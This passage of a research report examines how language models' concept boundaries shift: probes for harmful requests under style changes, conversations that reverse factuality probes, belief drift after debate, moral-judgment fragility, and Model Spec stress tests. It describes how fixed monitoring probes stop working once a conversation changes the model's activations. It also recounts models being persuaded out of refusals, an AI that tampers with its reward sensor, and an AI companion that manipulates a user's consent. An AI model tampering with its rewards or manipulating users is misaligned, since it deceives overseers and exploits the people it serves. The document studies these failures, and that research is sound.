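Unlike the shared score, the combined score requires knowing the request's context. Suppose the activations are three numbers, the constants are zero, and the shared direction is (1, 0, 0). The raw direction for direct requests is (3, 4, 0). Removing the part along the shared direction leaves (0, 4, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives the residual, (0, 1, 0). For role-play requests, let the residual be (0, 0, 1). A request with activations (0.5, 2, −1) has a shared score of 0.5. Its combined score is 2.5 if it is a direct request and −0.5 if it is role-play. A score *c* corresponds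 to a probability of harm of 1 / (1 + exp(−*c*)), so the probabilities for these three scores are 62%, 92% and 38%, respectively.

Training adjusts the directions to make a total loss as small as possible. The loss for one example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the right label. The total is

λ₁ · (average loss of *c*) + λ₂ · (average loss of *r*ₖ · *h*) + λ₃ · Ω,

where the averages give each context equal weight. The first term makes the combined score accurate. The second makes each residual useful by itself, so that it doesn't shrink into irrelevance. The third, Ω, is an optional penalty for a shared direction that works unevenly across contexts. The λs set how much each term counts.

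CARE's penalties come from three older methods for learning rules that hold across contexts. Let *L*ₖ be the average loss of the shared score in context *k*.

- **V-REx** (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences between the losses: Ω = variance of the *L*ₖ.
- **GroupDRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) originally gives more weight to whichever contexts have the highest losses. CARE's version penalises the gap between the worst context and the average: Ω = largest *L*ₖ − average *L*ₖ.
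- **IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) asks whether the same scaling of the scores suits every context. If all scores in context *k* are multiplied by η, then *d*ₖ is the rate at which the loss changes with η, measured at η = 1. The penalty is Ω = average of *d*ₖ².

If a direction has a loss of 0.2 on direct requests and 0.6 on role-play, its V-REx penalty is 0.04 and its GroupDRO penalty is 0.2. A direction with a loss of 0.6 on both would have no penalty under either method, although it does worse on direct requests and no better on role-play. A penalty on uneven losses is therefore useful only alongside a term that rewards accuracy.

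### How well CARE works

To test CARE on harmful requests, Karlekar and colleagues made style a misleading clue. In training, 95% of harmless requests were direct, and 95% of harmful ones used role-play, hypothetical framing or obscure wording. The researchers then tested the probes with the same link between style and harm, with no link, and with the link reversed. Each request kept its right label and only the mix changed, so this was a covariate shift. These are the results for Gemma 2B, a small model from Google:

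| Method | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by style alone (expected) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Ordinary probe | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| CARE, shared score | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, combined score | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

The shared score was slightly less accurate on familiar data but much more accurate on unfamiliar data. The combined score did no better than an ordinary probe once the link between style and harm changed. Nearly all the role-play requests in training were harmful, so the residual for role-play had probably learned to push the score towards "harmful" for any request in that style.

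On Qwen2.5 7B the gains were much smaller. With the link reversed, the shared score was right 44.5% of the time at one layer and 51.5% at another, compared with 33.6% and 37.2% for ordinary probes. CARE helped, but its accuracy was still close to chance, which is too low for a usable detector.

The researchers also tested an outside dataset, WildGuard, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The shared score was right 79.7% of the time on Gemma, compared with 66.5% for the next-best method. On Qwen, it was right 64.7% and 67.9% of the time at the two layers, both about three points above the next-best method.

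For toxicity, the contexts were the groups that statements were about. In training, 65% of the statements concerned LGBTQ people and 5% concerned each of seven other groups. On Mistral's small model Ministral 3B, CARE's shared score was 83.1% accurate when all eight groups were equally common, compared with 74.1% for an ordinary probe. At one layer of the much older GPT-2, the shared score was slightly less accurate than an ordinary probe (61.5% against 62.7%), but adding the residual raised accuracy to 68.0%. The researchers also tested five groups that had not appeared in training, using three combinations of model and layer. The shared score had the highest average accuracy on all three combinations and was best in 11 of the 15 comparisons.

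The reason CARE works is less clear. Used without CARE, the three older methods barely helped on Gemma, getting 47.0% to 47.5% right when the link was reversed. But the version of CARE that reached 81.5% used no evenness penalty and gave its second loss term a weight of zero, so the benefit must have come from the first term and from how CARE constructs its directions. Averaged over all the tasks, adding the GroupDRO penalty raised the shared score's accuracy from 84.5% to about 89%, while adding IRM lowered it to about 71%. These averages apparently come from data with the same mix as the training data, so they may not show what a penalty does after a shift.

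Another experiment casts doubt on the role of the context labels. In a grammar task, where the probe had to tell singular from plural subjects, the researchers randomly flipped some of the context labels. With half of them flipped, the labels carried no information. Yet when the link was reversed, the shared score's accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 75.0% on Ministral, and it rose from 83.5% to 88.0% on GPT-2. Ordinary probes got 7.2% and 19.2% in the same kind of test. So at least in this task, the shared direction's advantage did not depend on informative context labels. It may depend more on CARE fixing the length of its directions, while an ordinary probe's weights can keep growing to fit the training data. Nobody appears to have repeated the label-flipping test on harmful requests.

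Developers would still need context labels to train the residuals, and would have to decide which contexts matter. Labelling requests by style won't help much if the misleading feature is the language or the topic. The harmful-request probes learned from only 500 prompts each. The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters, so it isn't known how CARE would perform on the far larger models most people use. CARE also looks for a straight direction at a single layer, and would miss a concept that a model encodes in a more complicated way.

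## How a conversation moves a model's boundaries

A model can classify the same request differently without any change to its weights, because the classification also depends on the text that came before the request. Some of these changes are correct. For example, learning who sent a message asking a child to keep a secret can change how the model should classify it. Other changes come from tone, wording or the order of the text rather than from the facts of the case.

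### The same words, different activations

A language model computes the activations for each word from that word and everything before it, so its classification of a case *x* also depends on the context *c* and can be written as *f(x, c)*. As with Labov's cups, whether a changed classification counts as boundary drift depends on what belongs to the case. If *c* includes a relevant fact about the case, the case itself has changed. Otherwise the boundary has moved, though usually only until the conversation ends. An assistant with a memory feature may carry the context, and with it the shift, into later conversations.

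In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for regularities in how context moves a concept. They gave 23 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, about 1,000 English words. Each word appeared in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that stressed its category, its sensory qualities, its typical situations, the feelings associated with it or general knowledge about it. A word's shift is its activations in one of these five prompts minus its activations in the neutral one.

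Each word moved in its own direction and by its own amount, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. But the shifts followed some patterns. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete ones, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in size. Words that moved alike in one model also tended to move alike in another. To predict how a word would move in Llama, for example, the researchers found which other words moved like it in Qwen and averaged those words' shifts in Llama. These predictions were clearly better than those from shuffled data, which were close to useless.

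"Harm" and "consent" are abstract, so context may shift their meanings in more varied directions than it shifts the meaning of "hammer". This is only a guess, because the correlations are modest and the study measured single words, not judgments about cases. A regular shift can also be a mistake, though being predictable makes it easier to correct.

### A direction that reverses on opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied shifts large enough to reverse a judgement. Their main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They began with yes-or-no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "yes" was the right answer to half of them. For each question, they added each answer in turn and recorded the model's activations at the answer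 word. They then trained a probe on 90% of the questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, and tested it on the rest. The probe's weights defined a "factuality" direction. They derived an "ethics" direction in the same way from questions about ethics.

To summarise how well a direction separates the answers, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the right answer to question *q*, *a*⁻ is the wrong one, and the sum runs over all questions. If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe tends to score wrong answers above right ones.

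In the first test, a short scripted conversation, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample exchanges follow, including one in which the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. The factuality margin on the test questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the samples. The ethics margin also turned negative. The model's own answers reversed too, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B showed the same reversals with more noise.

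The model probably had not come to believe that the Earth was larger than the sun. In the original questions, the true answer was always the one an assistant was supposed to give, so a direction for "the expected answer" would have fitted the data just as well. This is another case of underspecification, because the data included no questions, such as those asked on opposite day, where the two answers differed. Lampinen and colleagues addressed this by refitting the factuality direction on ordinary and opposite-day questions together. They did not report refitting the ethics direction or testing it in any other conversation.

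### Conversations that reverse some answers

The refitted factuality direction still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two of them to Gemma as though it had taken part. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. These are the shares of questions that the model itself answered correctly:

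| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system it is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Similarly, the probe's margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions on each conversation's topic. An operator who checked the probe only with general facts would therefore have thought it still worked. The chakra result is more convincing than the one on consciousness, since people disagree about how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

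The results were much the same whether the researchers gave Gemma a conversation about consciousness that it hadn't written or held the conversation with Gemma itself. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

Fiction had a much weaker effect. After the model fulfilled a user's request for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the factuality margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had. It seems to matter that the model's earlier messages assert the false statements, since their presence in the context isn't enough to produce the full effect.

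### Playing a role, or a badly named direction?

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations change to suit the role it is playing. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the factuality scores swing back and forth as each side speaks. A lasting change of belief would not produce these swings. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions then moved back towards the correct answers, but didn't recover fully.

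Alternatively, the direction may never have measured what its name suggests. The opposite-day refit makes this less likely for factuality but doesn't rule it out. The direction could still track something like "what this speaker would assert", provided that opposite day counts as a game. Nothing in the study rules out this explanation for ethics, so the reversal is poor evidence that the model's boundary between right and wrong moved. A better test would refit the ethics direction in the same way and then replay a conversation in which the model gradually comes to defend cruelty.

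In a follow-up study, *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about simple statements, and found a separate factuality direction for each condition at every layer. Once the model's activations for true and false statements had separated in the earlier layers, the two directions were nearly parallel. In later layers, the lying direction rotated away from the honest one until it was almost opposite. The same rotation occurred when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from someone else's viewpoint. It did not occur when the model got facts wrong. This suggests that a lying model first represents which statements are true and then reverses that representation to suit the instruction. The researchers also copied activations from a few important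 components in the lying runs into the honest runs, which produced both false answers and the rotation. They conclude that the false answers and the rotation share a cause, not that the rotation causes the lie.

The result fits the role-playing account, but conversations may work differently. In Gemma, the chakra answers were already reversed at the earliest layers where factuality could be read reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and they stayed reversed from there, with no obvious early stage at which they were the right way round. The two studies used different models and read activations at different points in the text, so it's hard to say how much the difference in their results means.

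On either account, a fixed probe used to monitor a model may miss an answer at the end of a conversation that it would have flagged at the start, because the activations it reads have changed while its weights and threshold have not. CARE's separate adjustments for each context would help only if someone had identified the relevant kinds of conversation in advance. Attempts to control a model through such directions face the same difficulty. In one test, an adjustment that pushed Gemma towards "yes" without any earlier conversation pushed it towards "no" on chakra questions after the chakras conversation.

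### After a debate or a long read

The verdicts themselves also change in less theatrical conversations. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again. In some trials, two models debated a moral dilemma or a risky request, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing before answering survey questions on topics such as gun control. The table shows how often the stated position changed:

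| Model | After debate | After persuasion with facts | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% |

The debate and persuasion figures would probably be lower for an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers chose risky requests that one model in a pair accepted and the other refused. Claude often refused these requests and tended to convince its partner that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were presumably towards caution and not for the worse. The study didn't compare the models with people, and a person who never changed their mind in ten rounds of argument would not be showing good judgement.

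Changes after reading are harder to defend. They tended to follow the politics of the text, which might be reasonable if the text contained good arguments on the question. To test whether such arguments explained the changes, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. With 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. Masking had no consistent effect overall, which suggests that a text's general slant matters more than its content on the topic. However, the measure of closeness could easily miss a relevant argument made in different words.

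The models' actions changed as well as their stated views. When asked to choose between actions that implied one position or the other, GPT-5 and Claude each switched in about 40% of cases after a debate. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Checking a model's stated view early in a conversation could therefore miss a later change in its actions.

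### Facts, feelings and family

A single added detail can move a moral verdict without any long conversation. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for the sake of some good. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variants of each dilemma and measured the shift:

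shift = *P*(break the rule | variant) − *P*(break the rule | original).

They estimated each probability from 60 answers, using three ways of asking, both orders of the options and a fresh session each time. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and nobody saw two versions of the same dilemma.

| Variant | Change to the hostage story | People's average shift | Models' average shift |
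|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The killing could also prevent further crimes | 8.3 points | largest |
| Emotion | The hostages' screams can be heard on a recording | 10.5 points | middle |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 12.2 points | smallest |

Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule, much like people's. But people responded most to relationships, while models on average responded most to consequences. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts under the emotional variants correlated with theirs at 0.61. Each correlation is based on at most 20 dilemmas, so even a sizeable one could arise by chance. These results are therefore better evidence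 that the two kinds of agreement can differ than a basis for ranking the models.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control condition with morally irrelevant changes. The variants about consequences and emotion were ten or more words longer than the originals, so some of their effect might come simply from adding a sentence. An added sentence can't explain much of the effect of the relationship variants, which were only about a word and a half longer on average. Every variant was also written to make breaking the rule more attractive. Without variants that give reasons to keep the rule, it is hard to tell whether a model weighs reasons or goes along with whatever the last sentence supports.

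### Viewpoint and the form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested changes that should not affect a moral judgment. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote the posts, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The models could also answer that they needed more information.

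| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same post judged again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7–8% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9–12% |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's slang | 21% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 23% |
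| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 23% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55% |

Trivial edits changed the models' verdicts no more than asking the same question again. Persuasive remarks changed them only slightly more on average, but they could backfire. In one case, a man's girlfriend got severe anxiety from caffeinated tea, and he had questioned her decision to drink it. When his closing question became a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

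The 21% and 27% figures for the retellings can't be attributed to viewpoint alone, because the wording of the instructions and labels also changed. The models judged whether someone was "the Asshole" in the original posts, but whether the main person was at fault in the third-person versions. Just moving the instructions changed 23% of verdicts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked affects verdicts more than how the story is presented, but their figures can't be compared directly because they tested the ways of asking on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each main verdict. In the full set, most verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. Only 9% of them changed when the story was edited, compared with 54% of verdicts that blamed nobody. The smaller sample therefore had a much larger share of verdicts that change easily. The 55% figure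 is also doubtful because it relies on another model to sort free-form advice into the five verdicts, and its labels matched each human rater's only about half the time.

There is no human baseline for these changes. McCloskey and Glucksberg studied how people changed their answers, but they did not reword the questions, which were about categorizing things such as bookends rather than assigning blame. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, and changed 19% of their verdicts on the smaller sample.

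### Testing for sensitivity and drift

A model shows proper sensitivity when it changes a verdict because of a relevant new fact, and it drifts when it changes one because of something irrelevant, such as wording, order or viewpoint. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, describes a proposal by philosophers and Google DeepMind researchers to test models with both relevant and irrelevant changes to a case. In their example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference.

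Matched pairs, two versions of a case with one difference, can test for each. To test sensitivity, the difference should be a fact that changes the right answer. Suppose a patient agrees to a knee operation after her surgeon explains the risk of nerve damage. In the second version, the surgeon knows about the risk and hides it. Under the rules of informed consent, only the first agreement is valid, and the model passes if it gets both versions right. Some pairs should add a fact that makes consent valid, and others a fact that makes it invalid, so that a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. The fact should also appear among ordinary details. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing moral tests for using scenarios that already highlight the morally important features.

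A test for drift should compare two versions of a case that contain the same facts. The second version could tell the patient's story from the surgeon's viewpoint, or put it after twenty messages about gardening. The question and the answer labels must be identical. The model should also judge the original version twice, to show how often its answer changes anyway. If 24 verdicts in 100 change between versions and 8 in 100 change on repetition, about 16 points are attributable to the retelling. Changes that mostly go one way, such as 20 of the 24 going from "consented" to "did not consent", are better evidence of drift than an even split.

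Neither test is enough by itself. A model that calls every agreement valid would never drift, but it would fail every sensitivity pair.

To test longer conversations, researchers could remove the key sentence from the hidden-risk case and present the case after two different exchanges. In one, the user argues at length that patients who sign forms always consent. In the other, the user mentions that this surgeon hid the risk. Only the second exchange adds a fact about the case, so only the second should make the model doubt the patient's consent. Researchers could also run a probe on the same cases to see whether its scores follow the model's verdicts. If the scores reverse while the verdicts stay the same, the problem is probably with the probe.

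Some differences can't go into either test until someone makes a value judgement. For example, people disagree about whether it should matter that the hostages are your family. Sauter and Schirmer describe three views of what a model should do with such dilemmas: decline to answer, apply rules consistently, or weigh circumstances as people do. The choice can reasonably vary with the model's job. A system that allocates hospital beds has drifted if it favours a patient after learning that she is the administrator's sister, but that relationship is relevant when an assistant advises the administrator on whom to visit first.

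## When the world changes what a concept should cover

A conversation can temporarily move a model's concept boundary even when the world hasn't changed. But over the years, new technology produces cases that nobody had in mind when they learned a word or wrote a rule, and a judge who keeps to the old boundary can then be wrong. Someone has to work out where the boundary should go, and it isn't always clear that a right answer already existed.

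### Splintering and extrapolation

The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use four terms for this problem and its solution, all based on the idea of a world-model, a picture of how the world works and the concepts that go with it. Model splintering happens when features and concepts that are valid in one world-model break down in the move to another. Value splintering happens when a goal, preference or reward function becomes invalid as a result. Concept extrapolation means extending a feature or concept from one world-model to another. They call this value extrapolation when the concept is a value, a goal or something similar.

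One of their examples is an AI system whose reward rises as atmospheric carbon dioxide falls, as measured by detectors around the world. Normally, low readings mean little carbon dioxide. If the system learns to tamper with its reward signal, readings can be low even when carbon dioxide is high, which is model splintering. The reward then no longer represents what the designers wanted, which is value splintering. A system that had extrapolated the value correctly would keep trying to reduce carbon dioxide, even after discovering that it could fake the readings.

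Armstrong and Gorman attribute such breakdowns to the way most labels stand for collections of correlated features, so a label stops working when those correlations no longer hold. A reader of their post asked how this differs from underspecification. The two are closely related, since underspecification can go unnoticed for years until splintering produces cases on which the competing rules disagree.

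### How death came apart

Franklin and colleagues illustrate splintering with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could treat a stopped heart as death, because the other features of death came with it. The person never responded again, and the brain began to decay. An AI police officer trained on this definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing patients who soon recovered.

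During a heart transplant, surgeons remove the patient's heart while a machine keeps the blood moving, so the brain can survive without a heartbeat. Mechanical ventilators, which came into wide use in the 1950s, made the opposite case possible, in which a patient's heart could still beat after the brain had permanently stopped working.

| Case | Own heart beating | Blood circulating | Brain working | Can recover |
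|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death in 1900 | no | no | no | no |
| Patient during a heart transplant | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | yes | yes | no | no |

The transplant patient was easy to classify. Nobody wanted to call her dead, and doctors only had to spell out what people had always assumed, that death requires a permanent loss of circulation. The patient on the ventilator was much harder to classify. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death. It gave two practical reasons: the burden such patients placed on families and hospitals, and the controversy the old criteria could cause when surgeons needed organs. The first human heart transplant had taken place the year before, and if a donor with a beating heart was still alive, the surgeon who took the heart would kill him.

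An American model law of 1981 then counted a person as dead after either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain. So the law added brain death to the old criterion, whereas Franklin and colleagues, in their short version, say that brain death replaced it.

Medical evidence helped to decide this boundary, since it could show that patients who met the new criteria didn't recover, but not whether they were dead or alive and permanently unconscious. That depended on what people thought was lost at death, and partly on what they needed the label for. People still disagree. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to brain death, and she was legally alive there until 2018.

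Sometimes the cases change while the right boundary of a concept stays the same. Someone in 1900 who heard a full description of a transplant operation would presumably have said that the patient was alive. The right boundary for that case was the same all along, and a stopped heart had simply been a good proxy for death. It looks like concept shift only to a judge who sees nothing but the heart. But people in 1900 probably had no settled view about a brain-dead patient, and the committee and the lawmakers seem to have decided the question rather than discovered an existing answer.

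### Toys grown from brain tissue

Stuart Armstrong invented a case on which most people have no settled view today. A company trains an AI chief executive on good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. Everything then happens as the AI planned. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders are left with the only such bears in existence, which bring them prestige, listen well and manage their social media skilfully.

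Two concepts splinter here. "Value to shareholders" used to track the share price, which has fallen to zero. This is surprising but not morally puzzling, because someone could estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare that with the loss. Whether it was wrong to make the bears is a harder question. Armstrong says he is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but he notes that people keep pets, which are less sentient than humans. He would want to know whether the bears can suffer and what they prefer, and thinks he could decide either way.

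Some of this uncertainty is about facts. If the bears suffer, the existing concept of harm covers them well enough, as it covers dogs. If they feel nothing, a person may still object to the use of human tissue or to the creation of a contented servant. It's unclear whether "harm" is the right word for either objection, and more information about the bears wouldn't settle that.

Armstrong argues that people handle such cases by analogy, and that their conclusions may depend on which analogy comes to mind first or how they heard the story. He still thinks people rarely reach disastrous conclusions this way, and that a very capable AI would need the same skill, because almost any large plan would have side effects that nobody has considered. However, a verdict that depends on which analogy came first is poor evidence of what a concept should cover, and an AI that copied human extrapolation exactly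 would have the same weakness. Models' moral verdicts have similarly changed when researchers merely retold a story from another viewpoint.

### Has consent changed its meaning?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed encoding of values can keep an increasingly capable AI system aligned with people. The argument combines three problems. First, facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. A user who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction or may have misunderstood the question. Second, values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale, so a system must trade them off to act, in a way that the values themselves don't justify. Third, an AI system changes the world that people wrote its values for, and the categories they used can change meaning.

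Spizzirri thinks that the known remedies interfere with each other. For instance, a developer could collect fresh data on people's choices to keep up with a changing world, but the new data would still show only what people choose. Developers become trapped when they stop revising the specification. Spizzirri accepts that such closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, but thinks they become dangerous in autonomous systems.

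The example most relevant to this report is consent. A developer trains an assistant to get explicit approval before it does anything important. The assistant becomes part of a user's life and builds an emotional bond with her, because trusting users are easier to assist. She then approves things she would never have approved without the bond. According to Spizzirri, the concept of consent has "forked" into explicit approval and unmanipulated autonomy, and consent manipulated through an artificial relationship is a new ethical category. Retraining on new preferences wouldn't help, because people would express them in the old vocabulary.

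An AI companion is a new kind of threat to voluntary choice, but the existing vocabulary of consent already distinguishes voluntary choices from those made under undue influence. Medical ethics treats voluntariness as a standard condition for consent, and courts have long set aside gifts that people made under the influence of someone they trusted. In *Allcard v Skinner*, an English case from 1887, a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its head most of her property. Nobody had forced her, but the court held that the relationship itself raised a presumption of undue influence. She still lost because she had waited too long to sue.

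The requirement that approval be free of manipulation rarely mattered for software, because a confirmation box can't befriend anyone. When nearly every approval is free of manipulation, "she approved" and "she approved freely" fit the examples equally well. AI companions produce cases where the two rules give different answers. On this reading, the right boundary of consent is the same as before, even though the cases are new. The same goes for Spizzirri's other example, in which "transparency" splits into giving clear explanations and giving true ones, since people have always known that a convincing excuse may not be the real reason.

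Whether the condition is an old one affects the remedy. If it is, a model can learn it from new labels, as long as annotators see the months of conversation that led to the user's "yes" and not just the "yes" itself.

Spizzirri's argument is stronger for less obvious cases. "She wouldn't have agreed without the relationship" can't be the test for manipulation, since people reasonably do many things only because they trust someone. Suppose one user lets an assistant rearrange her appointments because it has been reliable for a year, and another pays for an upgrade because her AI companion tells her it would be lonely without her. Neither would have agreed on the first day, but only the second seems manipulated. Now suppose an assistant never sends a manipulative message, but is warm because its training rewarded whatever brought users back. The law of undue influence developed around people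 with motives of their own and doesn't obviously settle this case, so someone may have to decide how far the concept extends.

More frequent retraining would not satisfy Spizzirri, because each round produces another fixed target. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values form through continuing interaction and which could revise even the framework in which it understands them, but says it is an open question whether anyone can build one. The consent example suggests that such a system could also be dangerous. If an assistant revises its understanding of consent by interacting with users whose wishes it has shaped, they may teach it that their approval is enough. A fixed condition against manipulation would protect them better, with revisions left to someone outside the relationship.

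### Vehicles in the park

Philosophers of language and law have argued for decades about whether a word already applies or fails to apply to a new case before anyone decides. In 1945, Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the possibility that users of even a precise word will meet a case they never foresaw. This differs from vagueness. A vague word such as "heap" already has doubtful cases, which people can remove by fixing a number of grains. To illustrate open texture, Waismann imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or revives after it has died. The existing use of "cat" doesn't determine whether the creature is one, so speakers would have to decide. Since nobody can foresee every possibility, no definition can rule out all such cases.

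The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules, using the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises his view, a rule has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt". The ban clearly covers cars, but bicycles and toy cars are doubtful. Hart thought that existing law settles cases in the core before they reach a court, but that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra, where existing law gives no answer. A judge can choose more or less sensibly there, but is not discovering what the rule already meant.

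Lon Fuller replied in 1958 with the example of some local patriots who want to mount a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the ban should apply. Fuller concluded that nobody can find even the core of a rule by looking at one word, because readers rely on the rule's purpose throughout. His other example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the first man has literally broken the rule, though it was plainly meant for people like the second.

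If Fuller is right, a concept's purpose settles more new cases in advance than its dictionary definition does. The purpose of requiring consent is to protect a person's control over her own life, and approval that the other party has engineered defeats that purpose, so the case of the lonely companion's upgrade needs no ruling. But purposes can be unclear or conflict. The ban on vehicles should allow electric scooters if it is for quiet, but perhaps not if it is for safety. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should still look for a best answer, the reading that fits past decisions and shows them in the best light. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends his theory to AI developers.

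Each of these theories fits some cases in this section better than others. Fuller's explains why a transplant patient was never dead. Waismann's and Hart's seem closer to the truth about brain death and the teddy bears, where people disagree about both the purpose and which past decisions are relevant. Disputes can also arise without a new case. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested" concepts, such as justice and fairness, whose correct use people permanently and legitimately dispute. Harm may well be one of these concepts, in which case a ruling can settle what a platform will do without ending the dispute over what counts as harm.

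### Stress-testing a written specification

AI companies try to decide many cases in advance by writing long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules that users can't override, defaults that they can, and examples near important decision boundaries. In one example, the model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone can't replace such a document, because it doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs explicit rulings as well.

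Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where such guidance fails. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as business effectiveness and social equity. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had models write user requests that set the two against each other. In one request, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural communities less. To make the requests harder, they added versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one value. This produced over 410,000 requests, including a varied subset of more than 300,000.

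Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The disagreement on a request was the larger of two standard deviations:

*D* = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2).

The researchers' cut-off for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

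Companies may want different things, so disagreement between them doesn't show that any document is ambiguous. The researchers therefore also tested five OpenAI models, all meant to follow the same Model Spec. Three judge models checked the responses to 1,000 requests from each of three sets against the spec. A response failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve | High disagreement among the OpenAI five |
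|---|---|---|---|
| All five responses passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| All five responses failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

More varied answers make it more likely that at least one will fail. But if the document allows any acceptable answer, they should make it less likely that all will fail, so the last row is better evidence of a fault in the text. Among requests on which the OpenAI models differed, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

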